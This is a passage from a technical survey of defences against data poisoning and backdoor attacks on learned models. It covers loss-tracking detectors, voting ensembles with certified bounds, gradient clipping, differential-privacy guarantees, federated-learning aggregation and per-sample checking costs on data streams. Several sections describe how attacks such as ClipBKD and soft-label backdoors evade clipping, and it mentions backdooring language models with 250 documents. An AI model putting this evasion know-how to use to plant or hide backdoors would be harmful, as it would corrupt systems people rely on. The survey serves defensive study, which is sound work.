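*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that networks learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly, so a rule that flags only low-loss samples will miss the slow ones. Its method, BaDLoss, tracks each sample's loss throughout training, then retrains without the samples whose loss curves are unusual in either direction. Li and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker might deliberately keep the loss on the poison high, but they left this for future work because they didn't know how to do it without controlling the training.

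Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that some clean samples have losses as low as those of the poison, so no fixed loss threshold can separate the two precisely. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a network to have the backdoor and then uses it as a detector. It starts from the half of the data that an ordinary network fits best, where poison should be over-represented. In each round, the detector trains on the most suspicious samples and unlearns the apparently clean ones, so it gradually forgets the real task and keeps the backdoor.

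The detector then flags a sample as suspicious if it gives the sample's label a probability above one half. Late in the process, it wrongly flags many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses the first-round detector to recover them. HARVEY then trains a new network on the remaining samples. Zhao and Wressnegger report a worst-case attack success rate below 2% across six attacks and three types of network. They also report that none of the four earlier defences they compared resisted every attack.

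This method requires a lot of training. The split stabilises after about ten rounds, each with ten passes over the suspicious samples, and the final network then needs another 100 passes. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists other successors to anti-backdoor learning, including one that narrows the suspicious set step by step to reduce false positives.

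None of these methods can run as designed on data seen only once. Like the group detectors, they detect poison only after the network has begun to learn the backdoor.

Step 4 is more promising for a stream, because it repairs a model that has already learned the backdoor and needs only a small set of poisoned samples. An operator could keep recent samples with suspiciously low loss and periodically raise the model's loss on them. But clean samples that are easy to learn also have low loss, so a spam filter would probably set aside the same weekly newsletter repeatedly and then unlearn that it is legitimate.

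### Voting among separately trained models

Hammoudeh's dissertation, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), describes most existing defences as empirical and easy for an adaptive attacker to evade. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a provable defence, but only against a limited number of poisoned samples.

Their method divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and returns the class with the most votes. They assign each image to a part by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by k. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 391,207 goes to part 7. The rule uses only the sample itself, so adding or removing one sample never moves another to a different part. They also sort each part and fix the random choices made in training, so that the same samples always produce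 the same network.

Inserting or removing one sample therefore changes one part, one network and at most one vote. The worst that can happen is that this network switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after r changes the gap is still at least

n₁ − n₂ − 2r

and the answer can't change while this is above zero.

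Suppose 50 networks vote 40 to 10. After 14 changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the winner survives. After 15 it can be 25 to 25. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number in the list of classes. If that is the original winner, the guarantee covers 15 changes, and if it is the runner-up, it covers 14. In general,

guaranteed changes = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the defender uses the one that gives the lowest number. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered copy may land in a different part. The 40–10 vote therefore covers only seven altered images.

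A defender can apply this guarantee to data that may already contain poison. If the networks trained on that data vote 40 to 10, and the attacker made 14 changes or fewer, then clean data would have produced the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger pattern doesn't fool a model trained on clean data.

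The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network sees so little data. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, single networks were right 56.4% of the time and the vote 70.2%. At least half of the test images were both correctly classified and guaranteed against nine insertions or removals. The dataset has 50,000 images, while the Checkerboard attack described earlier altered only twenty. Using more parts raises the guarantee's upper limit of k/2 but weakens the networks. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee to five.

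The method does much better on easier tasks. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with 1,200 parts, it reached 95.9% accuracy with a guarantee against 448 changes. It also does better if the attacker can change only labels, because every network can then learn features from all the images. In that case, it reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and a guarantee against 392 changed labels.

### Getting more out of the vote

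Several teams have tried to improve the guarantee without giving each network even less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several overlapping training sets. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which the networks vote between the two leading classes, which effectively widens the gap between them.

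There may be little room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the underlying networks learn from as few samples as possible, though that factor can still be large in practice.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, address a different weakness. The original proof assumes that one poisoned sample is always enough to flip a network's vote, which is very pessimistic for a network trained on thousands of images. They calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand, then find the fewest label changes that would flip enough networks to change the ensemble's prediction.

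Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2, ties go to the current winner, and flipping any one of the eight requires 20 changed labels. The old rule guarantees that the outcome survives three changed labels. But the attacker has to flip four networks, which takes 80 changed labels, so the true guarantee is 79. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 parts without it. The result covers only label changes, and the exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

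*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to data in which samples are connected, such as social networks. The proof requires the parts to stay independent. The method assigns each connection to a part using the features of the two points it joins.

That requirement makes voting more suitable for a stream than it may seem. The hash rule can send each sample to its network on arrival, without storing it or comparing it with other samples. Each sample updates only one of the 50 networks, although every prediction requires running all of them. Levine and Feizi's sorting is impossible on a stream, but an inserted sample still affects only one network if each network forms its own batches and the honest samples keep their order. This no longer holds if the model's answers influence what honest users send next.

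The guarantee's limit on changes also applies over the whole life of the model. An attacker who supplies one sample in every thousand uses up 15 changes after 15,000 samples. Regularly retraining the networks from scratch on recent data would reset the count but leave each network with even less data to learn from.

Splitting the stream among fifty models also slows their adaptation to drift, because each model receives only a fiftieth of the data. In the one-number model, a single fast learner needs 22 honest readings to catch up with drift, and a group of fifty needs about 1,100.

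## Gradient clipping

Voting limits how many models a poisoned sample can affect. Gradient clipping limits how far it can move a single model, and it does so without trying to work out which samples are poisoned. The rule is

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where g is a gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and C is a limit that the defender chooses. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. The rule shrinks a longer one to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change.

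In the one-number model, a poisoned reading of 10 has a gradient of −10 when θ is 0. Clipping at 1 turns this into −1, so θ moves by 0.1 instead of 1. The next nine poisoned readings also move θ by 0.1 each, because the gap to 10 stays above 1. After all ten, θ is 1.0 instead of 6.5. Ten readings of 1,000,000 each would have the same effect. One honest reading of 0 then brings θ back below 1, whereas the unclipped learner needed eighteen.

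### Clipping a batch or each sample

A learner that updates on batches can either clip each sample's gradient and then average the results (per-sample clipping), or average the gradients and then clip the average (batch clipping). The two methods are identical for a learner that updates on one sample at a time.

With plain gradient descent, batch clipping ensures that no update moves the parameters by more than ηC, but one large poisoned gradient can still determine the update's direction. Suppose 99 clean samples each have the gradient (1, 0) and one poisoned sample has the gradient (0, −1000). The average is (0.99, −10), and clipping it at 1 gives about (0.10, −0.995). The clipped average points almost entirely along the poisoned gradient, and clipping has reduced the clean samples' contribution by about nine-tenths.

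Per-sample clipping reduces the poisoned gradient to (0, −1) before averaging, so the average is (0.99, −0.01). In general, k poisoned samples in a batch of B can contribute at most ηkC/B to an update. But the learner has to compute a separate gradient for every sample, which takes extra memory and time.

The limits below are for η = 0.1, C = 1 and B = 100. The last column assumes that the poison pushes in the same direction in every batch.

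| Method | Furthest push in one batch | Furthest push in 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Batch clipping, any amount of poison | 0.1 | 100 |
| Per-sample clipping, 1 poisoned sample per batch | 0.001 | 1 |
| Per-sample clipping, 10 poisoned samples per batch | 0.01 | 10 |

Clipping therefore slows an attack but does not cap its total effect. Over a long stream, the pull of the clean samples limits the attacker. Suppose every batch in the one-number model contains ninety clean readings of zero and ten poisoned readings of 1,000. Under batch clipping, θ rises by 0.1 per batch and reaches about 99.7 after 1,000 batches, almost the full limit. Under per-sample clipping, the poisoned readings push θ up by 0.01 per batch, while the clean readings pull it down by 0.09θ. These balance at θ = 0.11, where θ stays however long the attack lasts.

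Clean readings can counteract the attack here because they depend on the same parameter that the attacker is moving. Clean samples don't contain a backdoor pattern, so their gradients should do much less to counteract the changes that plant one. A patient backdoor attacker can probably get closer to the limits in the table than an attacker trying to shift the whole model.

The limits also assume plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If clipping makes all the gradients ten times smaller, Adam largely undoes the change. Under Adam, per-sample clipping still limits the poison's share of the average gradient, but ηC and ηkC/B no longer limit the step.

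### Gradient shaping

Clipping works best when poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. In one test they overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in roughly the opposite direction. The difference in length grew when they retrained a finished model instead of starting from scratch, because a finished model already fits the clean data and produces short gradients on it. This is encouraging for streams, where the model has usually trained on a lot of clean data before an attack begins.

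Another attack planted a backdoor by adding a white square to 1% of the images. In the first passes over the data, these images produced much larger gradients than clean ones, but the gap closed as the network learned the pattern. Clipping is therefore most likely to restrain a backdoor early in training.

Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any defence that reduces these differences in length and direction. They tested the idea with DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy that clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise in proportion to C. They ignored the privacy guarantee and looked for settings that stopped poison without losing much accuracy.

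The hardest targeted attack tested used correctly labelled poison with nearly the same learned features as the target. The attacker inserted it when the victim retrained a finished model. With a single poisoned sample and a simple classifier of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping reduced success to 1.3%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

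An attacker who could use several poisoned samples against the shopping classifier still succeeded in over 94% of trials, whatever the clipping limit. The tightest limit raised the average number of samples needed from 1.08 to 5.43, which is consistent with the factor k in ηkC/B. Noise was more effective against this attack. One noise setting cut the success rate to 7% and raised the average number of samples needed to 27.5, but the classifier lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

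Clipping gave mixed results against indiscriminate attacks. Hong and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished dresses from coats, adding poison equal to 40% of the clean training data. When the poison consisted of randomly mislabelled images, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Under the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, the tightest clipping limit reported for that test increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

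That attack put 3,970 copies of one "coat" and 350 "dresses" of two kinds into the training data. The classifier first learned to separate these points and only then adjusted to the clean images. Hong and colleagues call such poison unrealistic because it looks nothing like real clothing. Someone checking a fixed dataset would notice thousands of identical strange images, but there may be nobody checking an automated stream. Poison also made up two-sevenths of this training set, so per-sample clipping would let it keep two-sevenths of the influence.

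Gradient shaping can also be applied when retraining an existing model. The team trained the shopping classifier in the ordinary way and used gradient shaping only for the retraining. A single poisoned sample then succeeded in 17.8% of trials. When they used gradient shaping only in the original training and retrained on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, it succeeded in 16.7%. An operator could therefore get some protection from gradient shaping in offline training, even if the stream leaves no time for per-sample clipping. Attackers with several samples still succeeded every time against the second arrangement, though they needed 3.47 samples on average instead of 1.79.

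### A guarantee from differential privacy

DP-SGD's noise also makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Differential privacy requires that no single person's data have much effect on which model training produces, and this limits the effect a poisoned sample can have.

Suppose a learner uses random noise, so that the same dataset can produce different models. The learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one sample and any set S of models,

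P(model from the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from the second dataset is in S)

Here ε measures privacy, not the share of poisoned data or the limit on pixel changes. When ε is 0.1, changing one sample can alter the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) turned this into a defence. The attacker has a cost function that is never negative and decreases as the model approaches the attacker's target. In the one-number model, the cost for an attacker who wants θ to be 10 could be ½(θ − 10)². Let J be the average cost when the learner trains on clean data, and J₁ the average cost after the attacker alters one sample.

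The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of P(cost > a), taken over all a from 0 upwards. The models with a cost above a form a set, so the privacy condition applies to them:

P_clean(cost > a) ≤ e^ε · P_altered(cost > a)

This holds for every a, so adding up over all a gives J ≤ e^ε · J₁, or J₁ ≥ e^(−ε) · J. An attacker who alters k samples makes k such changes in a row, and each can multiply the cost by no less than e^(−ε). After k changes, therefore,

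J_k ≥ e^(−kε) · J

The proof holds however the attacker chooses the samples, so it covers adaptive attacks, backdoors and targeted attacks. But k is in the exponent, so the protection disappears quickly as k grows. The table shows the share of the original cost that the attacker can't remove.

| Altered samples | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
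| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% | practically 0 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. Against that many documents, differential privacy would need an ε below 0.003 just to guarantee that the attacker's loss stays at least half of what it would be without poisoning, and an ε that small requires a great deal of noise.

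The same argument limits indiscriminate damage, since k altered samples can multiply the expected error rate by at most e^(kε). If a model trained on clean data is wrong 5% of the time and ε is 0.1, ten altered samples can raise that to at most 13.6%. With thirty, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the error rate.

DP-SGD provides a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small probability δ that the main condition fails. Ma and colleagues show that the guarantee against poisoning then requires a score with a known maximum, and that enough poison can reduce the lower limit on its average to zero. For example, the score could be 1 if the model resists a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. If clean training always scores 1, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit reaches zero at 93 altered samples.

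Streaming has an advantage over training on a fixed dataset, where learners use each sample many times and every use adds to ε. If a learner sees a sample only once, the sample directly affects a single noisy update, and later updates depend on it only through that noisy result. The privacy loss for one sample therefore doesn't grow with the length of the stream. However, the attacker's k is still the total number of poisoned samples over the life of the model, as it was with voting.

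Ma and colleagues tested attacks on two private training methods other than DP-SGD, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. On a small artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering ten points reduced the attacker's loss only a little, although the theory allowed a cut of almost two-thirds. On a dataset of 1,598 wines with ε = 1, altering 100 made the model overrate a poor wine considerably. The attacks never did as well as the theory allows, so either private training protects better than has been proved, or better attacks are possible.

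### Attacks that fit under the limit

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found better attacks than ordinary backdoors. To measure how private DP-SGD is in practice, they trained hundreds of models with and without a few poisoned samples and checked whether they could tell the two groups apart. Ordinary backdoors were poor at making the groups distinguishable, even when the learner clipped gradients without adding noise.

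The paper explains the failure with logistic regression, where a sample's gradient is its features multiplied by a number that measures the model's error. Ordinary attacks try to make that number large. Clipping removes the benefit because, once the gradient exceeds the limit, doubling the error leaves the clipped gradient unchanged.

The ClipBKD attack relies on the direction of a poisoned sample instead of its size. It finds the direction in which the clean data vary least, places a sample of ordinary length there with the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and inserts a few copies. Clean samples produce almost no gradient in that direction, so even small gradients from the poison stand out. In a spam filter, the equivalent would be a word that legitimate mail almost never contains, so the weight the attacker gives it would stay in place.

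Jagielski and colleagues tested clipping on 6,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers, with at most eight poisoned copies. When every run started from the same parameters and used no noise, they could tell poisoned networks from clean ones perfectly at all three clipping limits they tried. When the starting parameters were random, tightening the limit from 2 to 0.5 reduced the attack's power, measured as the lowest value of ε that fits the results, from 0.79 to 0.10. A model on a stream starts each update from its current parameters, which an attacker may be able to see, so it is probably closer to the first case.

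These experiments measure whether the poison leaves a detectable trace, not how much harm it does. The poisoned and clean networks were all 96% to 98% accurate on their training data. The experiments still narrow the gap that Ma and colleagues left open. For typical DP-SGD settings, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated an ε within roughly a factor of ten of the theoretical guarantee. With a guaranteed ε of 4 on the shopping data, for example, they measured at least 0.46. Even if the true value is that low, ten altered samples reduce the guaranteed share of the attacker's cost to 1%.

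An attacker can also make the poisoned gradients smaller. *HaS-Nets* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) does this by changing the labels. An ordinary backdoor sample is labelled 100% "sneaker", but one in this attack might be labelled 40% "sneaker", with the other 60% split equally among the nine other classes. If the network currently gives "sneaker" a probability of 1%, the gap to the label is 39 points instead of 99, so the gradient is smaller. The backdoor still works because 40% is higher than the 6.7% for each other class.

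An ordinary backdoor with 600 poisoned images worked on 10% to 20% of attempts against gradient shaping on Fashion-MNIST, with a clipping limit of 4 and a little noise. The version with soft labels reached 63%, though its success varied a lot between passes over the data. On a convolutional network with varying amounts of noise, ordinary labels worked better because soft labels produce shorter gradients, which noise drowns out more easily. The largest amount of noise stopped the attack when 1% of the data was poisoned, but when 3% was poisoned, the attack worked on 85.9% of attempts.

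An attacker can use soft labels only if the system accepts probabilities as labels, and many systems accept only a single class. Sending several copies of an image with different ordinary labels would give the same average label, but each copy would have a long gradient, which per-sample clipping would shorten. ClipBKD does not need soft labels. Accumulative poisoning also works through many small updates.

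### Slower learning and lost accuracy

Clipping shortens every long gradient, including those of honest samples. Drift lengthens honest gradients, so clipping slows learning most when the model needs to change most. If the true reading in the one-number model moves from 0 to 10, a learner that clips at 1 needs 90 honest readings to reach 9, compared with 22 without clipping.

Clipping can also leave a permanent error when the data is honest. Suppose one reading in ten is a genuine 10 and the rest are 0. The mean is 1, but with per-sample clipping at 1 and large enough batches, θ settles at 0.11, as it did when the 10s were poison. A fraud detector that clips too tightly might learn very little from the rare, genuine frauds it gets wrong. Batch clipping wouldn't cause this error, because the average gradient here never exceeds 1.

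Adding noise also lowers accuracy. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, DP-SGD lowered accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images from 91.1% to 81.3% with one amount of noise and to 86.1% with ten times as much. More noise shouldn't improve accuracy, so results from single settings like these may be unreliable. Hong and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls partly because gradients get shorter as a model learns while the noise stays the same size, so noise makes up a growing share of each update. They propose scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass over the data, but note that this would give up the privacy guarantee.

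The clipping limit could adapt too. Hong and colleagues chose limits near the median gradient length, following common advice, and a learner on a stream could recompute that median for every batch. When the true reading jumps to 10, the median gradient length rises too, and the learner adapts as fast as it would without clipping. A poisoned minority can't push the median beyond the range of the honest gradients, but an attacker who supplies more than half of a batch can control it. A learner that updates on single samples would have to take the median over recent samples, which would delay the adjustment.

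### Clipping updates from many devices

In federated learning, the server receives one update per device, so it can clip each one without computing extra gradients. The arithmetic is the same as for per-sample clipping, with devices in place of samples. *SABRE-FL* (2025) uses the median as the limit, and *DOPA* (2025) tests fixed limits of 1.0 and 0.1.

Server-side clipping is meant specifically to stop an attacker from scaling up an update to outweigh the others. If a server averages ten updates, an attacker who controls one device can multiply its update by ten, so that the average contains the attacker's change in full. Clipping counters this by limiting the size of each update before the server averages them.

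*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this scaled attack with attackers who send ordinary-looking updates whenever the server selects their devices. A tenth of the devices were malicious, and the persistent attacks lasted 300 rounds. The figures show how often the backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer.

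| Attack | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, no clipping | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, scaled updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Persistent, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Persistent, pattern split among devices | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Persistent, unusual images | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Persistent, optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
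| Persistent, optimised pattern (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping eliminated the scaled attack but had almost no effect on most of the persistent ones. Dao and colleagues explain that only some of each malicious device's data is poisoned, so its updates differ little from honest ones. Clipping did help a model recover. After the attack on CIFAR-10 ended, the fixed pattern kept working on more than half of attempts for 127 rounds with clipping, compared with 263 without it. Limiting updates cannot prevent all of the optimised patterns' success, because they resemble natural features of the target class so closely that some worked on up to 60% of images before any poisoning.

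Krum, another rule for combining updates, has the opposite weakness. It favours updates that lie close to their neighbours, and it cut the success rate of the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 to 5.1%. The scaled attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time because the malicious updates lay close to one another. FLAME clusters the updates to find malicious ones, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise. In the same tests, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates that carried the fixed pattern, and the backdoor worked more often than with no defence.

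*ProtegoFed* (2026) argues that FLAME and similar defences address only deliberately malicious participants, although poisoned text from the web can also end up on honest people's devices. If most devices hold a little of it, k in the limit is nearly the whole group, and the median update is poisoned too.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that clipping can't be enough by itself. It sorts backdoor attacks by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest average. Clipping and outlier detection work against distant updates, but any rule that lets the model learn must accept updates that are close enough to that average. Fine-tuning the combined model on a small clean dataset works against close updates instead, since it can erase a weak backdoor but would have to overwrite much of the model to erase a strong one.

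The one-number model behaves the same way. With clipping, θ is 1 after ten poisoned readings, and 22 trusted readings of zero bring it down to 0.1. Without clipping, θ is 6.5 after the ten poisoned readings, and it takes 40 trusted zeros to bring it down to 0.1.

Fenaux and colleagues broke all thirteen existing defences they attacked, using at most four malicious devices out of twenty and sometimes only one. Their adversary knew the defence and saw every honest update before sending its own. Three combinations of an outlier defence and fine-tuning survived every test they ran. The fine-tuning needed gradient clipping because its high learning rate otherwise tended to destroy the model.

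Their server used about 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the training data. Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a federated server to hold clean data, since federated learning is meant to keep data on the devices. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the server could use public data or ask a few volunteers. On a stream, those samples would go out of date, like any other trusted data, and fine-tuning on them would then undo correct learning.

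## What it costs to examine every sample as it arrives

Unlike batch clipping, many defences compute something separately for each sample before the learner uses it. Some of these checks multiply the computation needed for training many times over, but others add less than a thousandth to it. Even so, researchers often say that per-sample analysis is too slow for a data stream. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), for instance, calls the statistical analysis of incoming data "computationally expensive and impractical".

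### Where the claim comes from

Zhu and colleagues cite two papers for the claim. In the first, Pang and colleagues say only that services may monitor accuracy or recall to save computation, and they cite the second, a set of interviews by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft asked developers and security staff at 28 organisations how they protect their machine-learning systems. Ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than named any other attack. Three gave no satisfactory answer about their defences, and 22 of the other 25 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25 of 28.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries already resisted such attacks,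 and one called the subject "futuristic" and worried more about ordinary malware.

The paper doesn't discuss how much computing time a defence takes or how models learn from streams. A later survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), accurately describes the interviews as a study of which threats organisations fear. The interviews are decent evidence that few organisations had defences in 2020, and they suggest that the reason was a lack of knowledge and tools. The claim about computing time could still be true, but it needs other evidence. Zhu and colleagues can't think it holds for every check, since their own defence runs each incoming sample through an old copy of the model and computes a score from the result.

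### Keeping up with the stream

Whether a check is too slow depends on how fast the data arrive. Suppose a sample arrives every a seconds on average, and one machine needs c seconds to check it and u seconds to train on it. The machine can keep up only if

c + u < a

If c + u is larger than a, the backlog grows without limit. Suppose a sample arrives every 10 milliseconds, and the machine takes 3 milliseconds to check it and 8 to train on it. That is 11 milliseconds of work per sample, so the machine falls behind by about nine samples a second. After a day, about 785,000 samples are waiting. A new sample will then wait 2.4 hours, and one that arrives a day later will wait 4.8 hours.

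A check that takes 1 millisecond brings the total down to 9 milliseconds, so the machine keeps up, but it still needs some spare capacity because real samples arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before processing is about 40 milliseconds when each sample needs 9 milliseconds of work, and about 490 milliseconds when each needs 9.9.

A second machine can check the next sample while the first trains on the current one, so c and u each have to stay below a, but their sum does not. Even a check that takes 100 milliseconds can keep up with this stream if eleven or more machines share the samples, though every sample then reaches the learner at least 100 milliseconds late. For checks that treat samples independently, the limit is therefore the defender's budget rather than a physical one. Training is harder to divide among machines because each update starts from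 the result of the last one. A check that uses the model's current parameters has the same difficulty, unless the defender accepts parameters that are a few updates old.

Attackers who tailor each batch to the current model must also keep up with the stream. Pang and colleagues needed 2.47 seconds on one graphics card to prepare a poisoned batch of 100 images. If a stream delivered a batch every second, that attacker would fall behind, but could divide the images among several cards to work faster.

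### Scoring a list of features

Pang et al. and Zhu et al. both used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters that reduces each image to 512 learned features before its final layer. Running one CIFAR-10 image through the network (a forward pass) takes roughly 560 million multiplications. The table compares this with the multiplications needed to score the 512 features afterwards. The last two rows use the numbers of stored samples that Pang et al. chose for their detectors.

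| Score | Multiplications per sample | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Slab | 512 | 0.0001% |
| Distance to each of ten class centres | 5,120 | 0.001% |
| Gaussian score with a full covariance matrix | 263,000 | 0.05% |
| Kernel density, 1,000 stored samples of the class | 512,000 | 0.09% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, 10,000 stored samples | 5.1 million | 0.9% |

The Gaussian score takes little computation per sample because the defender inverts the covariance matrix in advance. Inverting a 512-by-512 matrix takes roughly 130 million multiplications, about a quarter of a forward pass, and the inverse can be reused for every sample until the matrix changes. Multiplication counts don't translate exactly into time, because a graphics card also has to fetch numbers from memory and handles many small tasks inefficiently. But even if the scores took ten times longer than the counts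 imply, all of them would take less time than one forward pass.

Checking may not need an extra forward pass either. Training on a sample already starts with one, so the learner can score the resulting features and drop a suspicious sample before computing its gradient, which saves work. Networks with batch normalisation are an exception because they rescale each sample's features using averages over its batch. A poisoned sample would alter the features of the others in its batch before the check could remove it, so these networks need a separate pass for checking.

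The slab takes the least computation of any check in the table, and it was also the best of the filters that Wang and colleagues tested on streams. Those tests used simple models, so they don't show that a slab on learned features would do as well, but they are evidence that a check can be useful without much computation.

### Keeping the reference data current

The scores in the table compare a new sample with stored features, which go out of date because every update to the network changes the features it computes. If each update shifts one feature of all clean images by a hundredth of its standard deviation, always in the same direction, then after 300 updates an ordinary clean image lies three standard deviations from the stored centre. The detector then treats it as an outlier, although the images have not changed.

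The defender can prevent this by passing the stored images through the current network again, which takes 10,000 forward passes for 10,000 images. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a batch of 100 takes about as much as 300 forward passes. Refreshing the stored features after every batch would increase the total per batch from about 300 forward passes to 10,300, or about 34 times as much.

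Refreshing the detector's features every 100 batches adds a third to the compute needed for training, while refreshing them every 1,000 batches adds about 3%. But one of the slow attacks that Pang and colleagues ran finished within 1,000 updates, so a detector refreshed every 1,000 batches could have compared every new sample during the attack with features from before it began.

The Gaussian scores need less storage than kernel density or local intrinsic dimensionality, but they can take more computation to refresh. Pang and colleagues computed the averages and covariances from every training image that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, one refresh would take up to 50,000 forward passes, as much computation as training on 167 batches. A defender could use fewer images, but would need more than 512 to estimate an invertible 512-by-512 covariance matrix.

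Another solution is to compute the features with a second network whose weights are frozen. The stored features then stay valid however much the learner updates, but each sample needs an extra forward pass, which adds a third to the computation required for training alone. The frozen network can also extract only the kinds of features it learned before the stream began, and concept drift will still make the stored images outdated.

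### Checks that need more training

Spectral signatures require two full rounds of training, one before scoring the samples and one after removing the suspicious ones. With 50,000 images and 100 passes over the data, each round takes as much computation as 15 million forward passes. Scoring takes another 50,000 forward passes, and the covariance matrices for all ten classes take about as many multiplications as 23, so almost all the computation is in the training. A learner on a stream that used each image once would need the equivalent of only 150,000 forward passes, about 200 times less than the defence.

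RPP measures how much a network's answer changes under random noise. It needs less computation once a network has learned the backdoor. Each noisy copy of a sample adds a forward pass, so three copies take about as much computation as training on the sample.

Adversarial training falls between these. Each of the K steps in its search requires a forward and a backward pass, so the search adds about K training passes. With the seven steps that Tao and colleagues used, training takes up to eight times as much computation as usual. Software can reduce this to a little under six times by skipping the parameter gradients, which the search doesn't use. On a simulated stream, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training took about 18 times as long per batch as ordinary training. The search can't be done in advance, because the worst nearby input depends on the model's current parameters.

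### Testing a sample's effect on the model

Distance is only a proxy for harm. A defender could measure harm directly by training with and without a sample and comparing the two models on trusted data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed such a test, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

They were defending SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, against what they called a dictionary attack. The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, and the filter then starts to associate ordinary words with spam. In their tests, 101 such emails among 10,000 made the filter useless. SpamBayes gives each word w the raw score

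score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in half of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. Its score is 0. One dictionary email raises it to 0.0004, which no test would notice. With only ten emails of each kind, the same dictionary email raises the score to 0.15.

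RONI therefore tests each message on very small training sets. If adding the message makes a filter trained on such a set much worse, the real filter never trains on it. Nelson and colleagues used 20 training emails and 50 test emails, and repeated the test five times. They report that this significantly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack.

Each email requires five small training runs and 250 test classifications, even if the defender reuses the results from filters trained without that email. At a million emails a day, that is 250 million classifications. This may be practical for SpamBayes, because adding an email to its training data only raises some word counts and scoring an email is quick.

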